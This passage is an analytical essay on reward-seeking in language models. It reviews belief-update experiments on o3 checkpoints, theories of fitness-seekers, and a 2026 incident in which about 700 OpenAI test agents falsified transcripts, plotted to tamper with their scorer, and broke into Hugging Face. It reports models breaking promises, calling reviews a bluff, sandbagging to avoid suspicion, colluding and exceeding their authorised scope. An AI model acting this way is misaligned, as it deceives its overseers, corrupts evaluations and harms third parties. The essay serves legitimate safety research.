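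Turner set a demanding standard for evidence that would prove him wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to produce a reward optimiser, as he defines it, that chose reward over finishing its task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal. A system trained on examples of reward maximisation, or told to maximise reward, would not count.

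He still predicted that this would not happen spontaneously, but thought it more likely than he had in 2022, partly because models learn from their training text that clever AIs are supposed to pursue reward, and may come to act that way. He also thought it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

His third reason was that a language model knows what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so he withdrew his old argument that an agent would form its values before it knew anything about reward. If the model already has some tendency to think about getting reward, training can strengthen that tendency from the first step.

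### Which results survive the reply

Africa and Ting showed that control of the reward channel causes grade inflation. Their result does not depend on the model's motives, so it holds even if the model was only forming a habit. However, their experiment does not meet Turner's standard, because the model never had to choose between a higher reward and a better answer.

Turner mentored the work on perfect answers and regards it as support for his view, since training seems to have strengthened the thinking that led to an answer as well as the answer itself. A reader pointed out that this goes further than the evidence, because the experiment varied only the written reasoning, which may affect what a model learns without being the real cause of its answer. The narrower finding, that written reasoning affects what the model learns, still explains how gaming can increase without any desire for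 reward, so it doesn't contradict Turner's position.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* is the hardest of the three to classify because the model did edit its reward function. Turner still counts it in his favour, pointing out that the model almost never made the edit even though its reward function was obviously broken. He puts the number of edits at 8 in 33,000 trials, while Denison and colleagues reported 45. Both rates are far below his 70 per cent.

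The difference from the untrained model matters even though the rate is low. Training on milder kinds of gaming produced a few serious cases in a situation the model had never encountered, and training against the milder kinds did not remove them all. This is good evidence that gaming can spread to tampering, whatever the model's goal was. A developer who ran only a few hundred trials could easily miss tampering this rare. At a rate of 0.14 per cent, 500 trials would show no tampering about half the time.

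## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

When a grader rewards the right thing, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts just like one that pursues the intended outcome. If the grader approves only programs that work, both models write working programs, the first to win approval and the second because users need them. Both get the same scores, so training doesn't favour either, and an observer can't tell them apart. They behave differently only if they believe that the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want.

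In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models believed their grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and adjusts its actions to suit what it thinks the grader rewards. A high score alone isn't enough, because an agent with a habit of pushing blocks may also collect a lot of reward. That agent will keep pushing blocks after it learns that the grader now rewards something else, while a reward-seeking agent will change what it does.

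### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to change what a model believes its grader rewards would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, though a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow users over the stated grader. This seemed loyal to users, but the reason it gave was that it expected graders to reward that choice.

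Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of memos, news stories, academic papers and other documents set in a world where some false claim is true. The researchers train the model under study to predict this text, and it comes to treat the claim as a fact. The documents describe only what various parties prefer and never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might simply imitate that AI.

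Instilling one preference at a time did not work. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents about a fictional EU regulation that required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that leadership would want its code to comply. In the same way, a model that learns what its grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing.

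The solution was to set two parties against each other. For example, Python programmers can put either single or double quotation marks around text, and the program runs the same way. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Generate about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards single quotes, and as many in which leadership requires double quotes. In one, an invented transcript of a company meeting, "Sam" calls double quotes "a commitment".
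2. Train one copy of the model on both sets.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and measure how often each uses mostly single quotes.

The *contrastive gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy uses single quotes in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A general preference for single quotes would raise both rates, so it would largely cancel out. A model that sided with leadership would have a negative gap.

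The researchers repeated this with two other style choices: whether to build a list in one expression or in a loop, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. Besides the grader and leadership, they also included users of AI coding assistants and, as a control that should matter little to a model writing code, EU law.

### One broken promise

Quotation marks have no moral importance, so Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about honesty. The documents describe situations where a rule prevents an AI from finishing a task. In one version, the grader rewards the AI for secretly breaking the rule and finishing, while leadership wants it to admit failure. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while leadership wants the task finished.

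They then gave the models a programming task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get the administrator rights it needed, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. It could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

One transcript comes from a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers had trained it on the documents in which the grader rewards finishing. In its reasoning, the model recalled a passage, absent from its prompt, about leadership treating any broken commitment as a failure. It considered reporting honestly that it could not do the task, but concluded that the grader would run the tests and fail that answer. The model made the promise, described its plan as "explicit deception", and used the tool without telling the user.

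The researchers selected this transcript for its clarity, and Turner's caution about models' stated reasons applies to it. The promise-breaking rates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on what the model writes about its motives.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
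| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late checkpoint by nearly 70. It also had a much larger effect on the late checkpoint than on the early one in a second test, where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents. Teaching it that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, perhaps because it already assumed this. Teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the promise-breaking, even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. In both conditions, the checkpoint usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, even though it believed leadership opposed it.

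The early checkpoint broke its promise less often in both conditions than it had before it was given the documents. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty makes any model more honest, but this would not explain the difference between the two conditions, because both sets of documents discuss honesty. The honesty test only compared the grader with leadership, so we can't tell from it whether the late checkpoint would respond as strongly to a conflict between, say, leadership and users. The tests of coding style did include such comparisons.

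### The grader's growing influence

The o3 checkpoints came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from this stage and trained 36 copies of each, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

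The average gap in the grader's favour grew over training, whether the other party was users, leadership or EU law. In all three cases, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounded to 1.000. The gaps between the other three parties changed less. The probabilities of an increase were 0.62 for users against leadership, 0.84 for leadership against EU law, and 0.98 for users against EU law. If training had merely made the model more responsive to documents, all six gaps should have grown by similar amounts.

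The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but on a set of longer programming exercises the probabilities of an increase were only 0.60 to 0.81. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. The researchers therefore treat reward-seeking as specific to particular kinds of situation, and they caution that their evidence of an increase comes from a single training run.

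To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, to please the grader, users or leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps matched the party each version was trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, because the original model leaned towards the grader even more. This is plausible, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which party the model favours overall.

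A second check used models that had learned to tamper. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and another model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where a program earned reward by passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files. On the choice between a single expression and a loop, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

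### Memory, belief and habit

A late checkpoint might follow the grader more often only because it remembers the documents more often. Every checkpoint could recall what it had read when asked directly, but the later ones mentioned it more often while working. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference and made no mistakes about either. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair that included the grader. But on the ten task sets they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses.

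The filter also accepts responses that recall only the grader's preference. In a transcript about quotation marks, a late checkpoint remembered that the grader rewarded single quotes, apparently forgot that leadership wanted double quotes, and used single quotes throughout. This still fits the definition of reward-seeking, because the model thought of the grader without prompting and did what it rewarded. But since the model didn't knowingly side with the grader against leadership, the transcript is weaker evidence of what it would choose with both preferences in mind.

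Another possibility is that later checkpoints find the documents about graders easier to believe. A model with long experience of automated grading might accept that a grader checks quotation marks but doubt that a company's leadership cares about them. When the researchers asked models to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all parties, with no clear advantage for the grader. They consider this weak evidence because a model's ratings may not reflect what it absorbs in training. They also have not tested the grader against Python's official style guide, which would show whether the model associates coding style with graders in particular or with any authority on code.

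One reader discussing the study suggested two other explanations for the behaviour. The first was that a model learns about tests, examiners and success criteria from ordinary text, and reinforcement learning then strengthens these ideas whenever they help it earn reward. Tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests may resemble school exams closely enough to make the model think of graders. The reader also suggested that the cause might be a learned persona. A model that has learned to play an AI assistant trained by OpenAI may also have read that developers train such assistants to maximise reward, and may act as it expects that character to act.

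These ideas explain where reward-seeking comes from, but they do not show that the measurement is wrong. If a model plays a character who cares about graders, its behaviour still depends on what it believes about graders. The small gap at the early checkpoint suggests that text alone doesn't produce the full effect, since that checkpoint had presumably been trained on the same descriptions of AI training. Reinforcement learning could still have strengthened the persona. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't distinguish a persona from a motive the model would have in any role.

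Habit is a more direct alternative explanation. In a related online debate, one writer distinguished reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward, and argued that most everyday misbehaviour by models looks like reflex. Models often keep a habit after being told that their user dislikes it, whereas a model trying to please anyone should drop it. But a fixed reflex cannot explain the promise test, because the late checkpoint changed its behaviour after learning new facts, without being rewarded for the change. Training might have instilled a more general reflex of recalling what graders reward and doing it, but a reflex that responds so readily to new information is hard to distinguish from a goal.

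### Approval as an end or a means

Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking without specifying why a model seeks approval. It may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding changes to its network or gaining influence later. Their measure does not distinguish these motives. In the promise test, a model with either motive would use the tool when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and keep its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

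The difference matters for the reference account because only a model that values approval for its own sake has a goal about the signal. Another model might want to keep its present values and expect developers to retrain it if it scores badly. Its goal is about the state of its own network, and it seeks approval only to protect that state. The narrow reference account explains the first model but not the second. The exploitation account describes how the second model uses the grader, but designers who wanted a helpful assistant never specified that goal at all.

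The two models also require different precautions. The first may keep trying to please graders as long as it thinks they are there, while the second has no reason to please them once they can no longer modify it. A developer who measured a large gap would not know which behavior to expect.

A third kind of model has the right goal but a false belief about what users want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but whose training has convinced it that users want whatever earns reward. It would behave much like a reward-seeker until someone persuaded it otherwise. Some of the contrastive documents could correct this belief, because they state that users want the opposite of what the grader rewards. If a model believes and remembers those statements but still does what the grader rewards, that is evidence against this explanation of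 its behavior.

### Reasoning about the grader without prompting

Models also think about graders when nobody has taught them anything new. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. The checkpoints took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so some of those actions came with no stated reasoning about graders.

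The study cites similar findings from other developers. Anthropic reported that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

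Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But Anthropic described the effects as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests the same tendency in a simple setting where the question of whether the scenario is real doesn't arise. The model has to output a number, and a field in the prompt hints that odd numbers earn reward, which conflicts with the instruction. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the version OpenAI released.

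To check whether the model followed the hint only because it was conspicuous, the experimenters renamed the field. As training progressed, the model became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss", which would be just as conspicuous. The experimenters also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

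Warnings had a limited effect. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, that an audit was almost certain, or that a person would review its reasoning after any violation. In some transcripts, it concluded in its reasoning that the threat of review was a bluff.

Some people who saw this reasoning concluded that the model was "just" seeking reward in the current episode, and so was less worrying than one with a hidden long-term plan. One of the experimenters replied in a comment that the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". The model reasoned so much about each test's real purpose, and about what its creators would want it to think, that its transcripts could support almost any interpretation.

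Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a model with a long-term plan should avoid such an obvious hack because getting caught could prompt its developers to retrain it. The experimenter answered that the model might reasonably expect a trivial hack in a toy test to have no such consequence. The experimenter added that the model could also have adopted reward-seeking as a means and then followed it as a rule of thumb, without thinking about the original purpose each time. The experimenter did not believe this model was pursuing a coherent long-term plan, since it could not do long tasks, but argued that its willingness to take the reward did not prove it wanted reward for its own sake.

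### Several targets close to reward

A model that values something about its training for its own sake may value something other than reward. In January 2026, Alex Mallen argued in *Fitness-Seekers* that the usual picture of a reward-seeking AI covers only one of several equally plausible motives. He calls AIs with any of these motives *fitness-seekers*, because they aim at whatever causes training and deployment to select them, or at something close to it.

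The familiar kind of model in this group aims for a high reward on the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. A second kind aims to have training reinforce its current action. Reinforcement learning often strengthens an action according to its *return*, the total of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case every action's return equals that reward. The two kinds of model then behave identically, and training can't favour either. A third kind aims to be deployed, and will give up reward if that improves its chances.

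Mallen's argument for all three is that each is a simple goal that works across every training task. A schemer, which seeks reward only to serve a long-term goal, needs an extra step of reasoning to connect the two. That step never improves its performance in training, so it might fade away. Mallen is not certain that training will produce fitness-seekers, but he sees no reason to expect them to seek reward on the episode rather than one of the other two goals.

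He suggests an *honest test* to tell some of these motives apart. Developers would truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The table gives idealised predictions for an AI that believes the offer.

| What the AI wants | Follows the grader over users? | Maximises its reward in an honest test? |
|---|---|---|
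| What users and developers want | No | No |
| Reward on the current episode | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement of its current action | Yes | Yes, if one action is enough |
| To be deployed | Yes, if approval helps | No |
| A long-term goal that approval serves | Yes, if approval helps | No |

The contrastive gap separates the first row from the rest, and the honest test separates the middle two goals about reward from the others. Neither method can distinguish an AI that wants to be deployed from a schemer. An AI might also doubt the offer and expect developers to interrupt it as soon as it misbehaved, which would make the honest test much less informative.

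This complicates the idea that a tampering agent's goal refers to one wrong thing. The battery reading was the last step in a chain that began with the charge, but the chain for reward continues past the number. The grader reaches a verdict, the system records a score, training uses a number to update the network, the updated network behaves differently, and developers decide whether to deploy it. A model's goal could refer to any of these steps. Mallen describes a bug that lets an AI overwrite the number used for training while the tests still fail and the recorded score stays low. An AI whose goal was the number used for training would exploit the bug, but one whose goal was a good recorded score would gain nothing from it.

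The exact target also determines how developers could satisfy the AI. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes that if an AI only wants a grader to assign a high score, developers can provide one without changing the deployed model. If it wants actual reinforcement, developers would have to update some copy of its network. An AI that wants to do the important work itself would be harder to satisfy, because developers would have to trust it with that work.

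The broader reference account, which covers any goal about the wrong thing, fits all of these. It still explains why two equally capable models respond differently when their beliefs about the grader change, but it no longer identifies the wrong thing. Deployment is a state of the world, like the rocks that one of the gridworld agents collected, rather than a signal about the task. An accurate grader would not stop an AI from wanting to be deployed.

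The broader version also makes it harder to confirm that a repair worked. If developers see an AI seize its reward in an honest test and train it until it stops, they may have given it the intended goal. But they may instead have taught it to distrust honest tests, or selected for a version that wants to be deployed and knows that seizing the reward would prevent that. In all three cases, the AI would leave the reward alone the next time developers ran the test.

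## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: agents investigating their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing formed a false belief about their grader. Hundreds of them acted on it, and in the process they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents formed this belief on their own, whereas Højmark and colleagues chose what their models believed about the grader.

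Two reports on the break-in came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the events and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

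### The task and the scale

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent received software with a known vulnerability and had to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, agents had to use only that vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

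Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found a place where they could leave messages for one another. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

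About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, some internal data and four private code repositories.

### A correct flag that agents expected to fail

Agents on the board took less than four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), to work out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could then produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the software. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting those flags.

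The agents on the board didn't know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a model would read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if the correct flag had already appeared in its transcript, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

They spent the next few days trying to make this imagined scorer accept their flags. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them on three approaches:

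- replacing the target software with an altered version that the intended vulnerability could exploit
- falsifying transcripts and logs
- interfering with the scoring process itself.

Falsifying a transcript is sensor tampering, and interfering with the scoring process is reward-function tampering. Replacing the target is more like building a small dome around each barometer. The scorer would receive an accurate record of a working exploit, but the exploit would work only on software the agents had altered.

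Submitting the flag to OpenAI's actual scorer would have been specification gaming, because the scorer would have worked as written. The agents passed up this easy option because they were preparing to tamper with a stricter scorer that did not exist. They never found a general way to get past it, but in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those studied, an agent ran small tests in which it falsified part of its own record.

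### What they wanted from Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents inferring that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys.

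The circumstances support them. An answer key would have been of little use to the agents, because they could already produce correct flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer judged submissions.

The investigators also had AI agents label the reasons for joining that appeared in 100 transcripts from agents that joined during the busiest hour.

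| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

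An agent could have several reasons, and at least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two, so the counts of 97 and 89 don't show which mattered more. The analysis therefore also assigned each agent a primary motive. This was understanding the scorer or getting its code for about 60 per cent of agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues caution that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent could want the records for some purpose other than copying a solution.

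The investigators express limited confidence in these numbers. One half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for their analysis. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so people could not have read them all in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have.

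The split between 60 and 30 per cent is therefore rough. The evidence that the agents put great effort into understanding and fooling their scorer is much stronger, because the investigators could also directly examine messages, assignments and falsified records.

### Three readings of the agents' behaviour

The agents' goal may have been to get a good score, or it may have been to do the assigned task, in which case they studied the scorer to find out what the task required. They may also have had no goal and been repeating behaviour that training had rewarded. These explanations lead to different predictions.

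| Situation | Goal is the verdict | Goal is the assigned task | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a correct flag obtained the wrong way | Submits it if the scorer will accept it | Does not pass it off as legitimate | Submits it, if correct flags earned reward in training |
| The agent learns how the scorer works | Uses this to appear to qualify | Uses this to meet the requirements | Makes no special use of it |
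| The agent recognises that an attack is outside the task | Continues if it may help | Stops | Continues |
| The agent can help others by risking its own task | Refuses, unless it expects to fail anyway | Refuses | Helps, if training rewarded helping |

The agents' treatment of the flags fits the first reading best. They held the flags back because they expected the scorer to reject them, and worked on getting them accepted. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed falsifying transcripts always said the aim was to fool the automated scorer. They rarely discussed hiding anything from people. They also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

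The agents' willingness to help each other fits less well. Some set up scripts to send the board information about the scorer after they had submitted their own work and could no longer benefit. Others risked disabling their own target software. But recruiters looked for volunteers that were running out of budget, and many volunteers believed they were already poisoned, so they had little to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed because it thought its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another deleted its experiment because it put the chance of a benefit below 5 per cent and the risk to its own submission at perhaps more than 20 per cent.

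Those calculations suggest that the agents cared about their own verdicts. But an agent that cared only about its own verdict would have had no reason to help others when it could get nothing in return. Either the agents' goal included other agents' verdicts, or something else also influenced their behavior.

The second reading has some support. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations, and most messages in the board's first hours were about finding valid solutions. An agent with an impossible task might reasonably try to find out what its examiner wanted. But the instructions had already specified which vulnerability to use, and the agents discussed that rule at length, so they needed the scorer's code only to look as if they had followed it.

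They also knew that the attack was outside the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such refusals were rare. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person to the misconduct, and none that did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

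A defender of the exploitation account could reply that the agents were rationally trying to get a pass in the most promising way. The scorer they imagined was even correct in one sense, since it would have given the right verdict on any honest transcript. But if "the task" means getting a pass, the second reading becomes the same as the first.

The best evidence that the agents acted out of habit comes from before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get around its restrictions after receiving a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Four days later, another agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. The main model in the July attack was trained while agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour behind the break-in emerged in May, and that it was as much a failure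 of alignment as of security.

Some of the agents' behaviour in July also looked automatic. They often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in, and many took on work with little thought about whether it would help their own task. Some poisoned agents deleted local logs even though they thought the scorer probably used a different record.

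But if the agents had simply had a habit of submitting correct flags, they would have submitted them on the first day. Instead, they changed their plans because of something they had read about the scorer, much as the late o3 checkpoint did after training on documents about its grader. They also designed experiments to find out how the scorer ran. Training could have instilled broader habits of working around obstacles and helping other agents, and these could exist alongside a goal about the verdict. The events in May show that agents behaved this way during training, but not that training rewarded them for it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

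A goal about the verdict best explains the agents' work on the scorer, while habit helps explain why so many joined and gave so much help. The second reading is the weakest, though it may be true of some of the 700 agents.

### Three scores for the same model

A month before the break-in, METR had trouble separating the scorer's verdict from the actual outcome when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by testing the model on tasks of many lengths.

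GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, so its estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it discarded the runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose the model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It completes three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the five runs are discarded, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The first method therefore puts the time horizon below 40 hours, and the other two put it above.

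The highest figure measures how long a task the model can get a pass on, whether or not it does the work. The lowest is the closest to what a user would care about, but it may be too low, since the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes instead that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it tends to cheat when it is stuck.

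### What nobody varied

The incident shows that agents can spend days trying to tamper with their scorer without any person telling them to. The transcripts are also strong evidence against two simple explanations, that the agents misunderstood the rules and that they were only repeating fixed actions. But the transcripts can't show what the same agents would have done with different beliefs, because nobody varied them.

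The transcripts also lack a good comparison group. OpenAI found most of them by searching for agents that had used the message board, so the investigators could not compare these agents with others that had received the same tasks but never found the board. Wijk and colleagues think impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but testing it would require running the same model on solvable tasks with the same opportunities to cheat.

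An experimenter could distinguish the three readings by giving copies of the model the same impossible tasks and changing only what the copies believe about the scorer. If one group believed the scorer checked only the flag, agents pursuing the verdict should submit the flag within hours and leave Hugging Face alone. Agents trying to do the task as instructed should still not pass the flag off as legitimate, and agents acting from a habit of exploring should keep exploring. If another group believed nobody would score their work, agents pursuing the verdict should lose interest in the scorer.

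Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They had six days at OpenAI for their investigation. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that it wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforce such misbehaviour.
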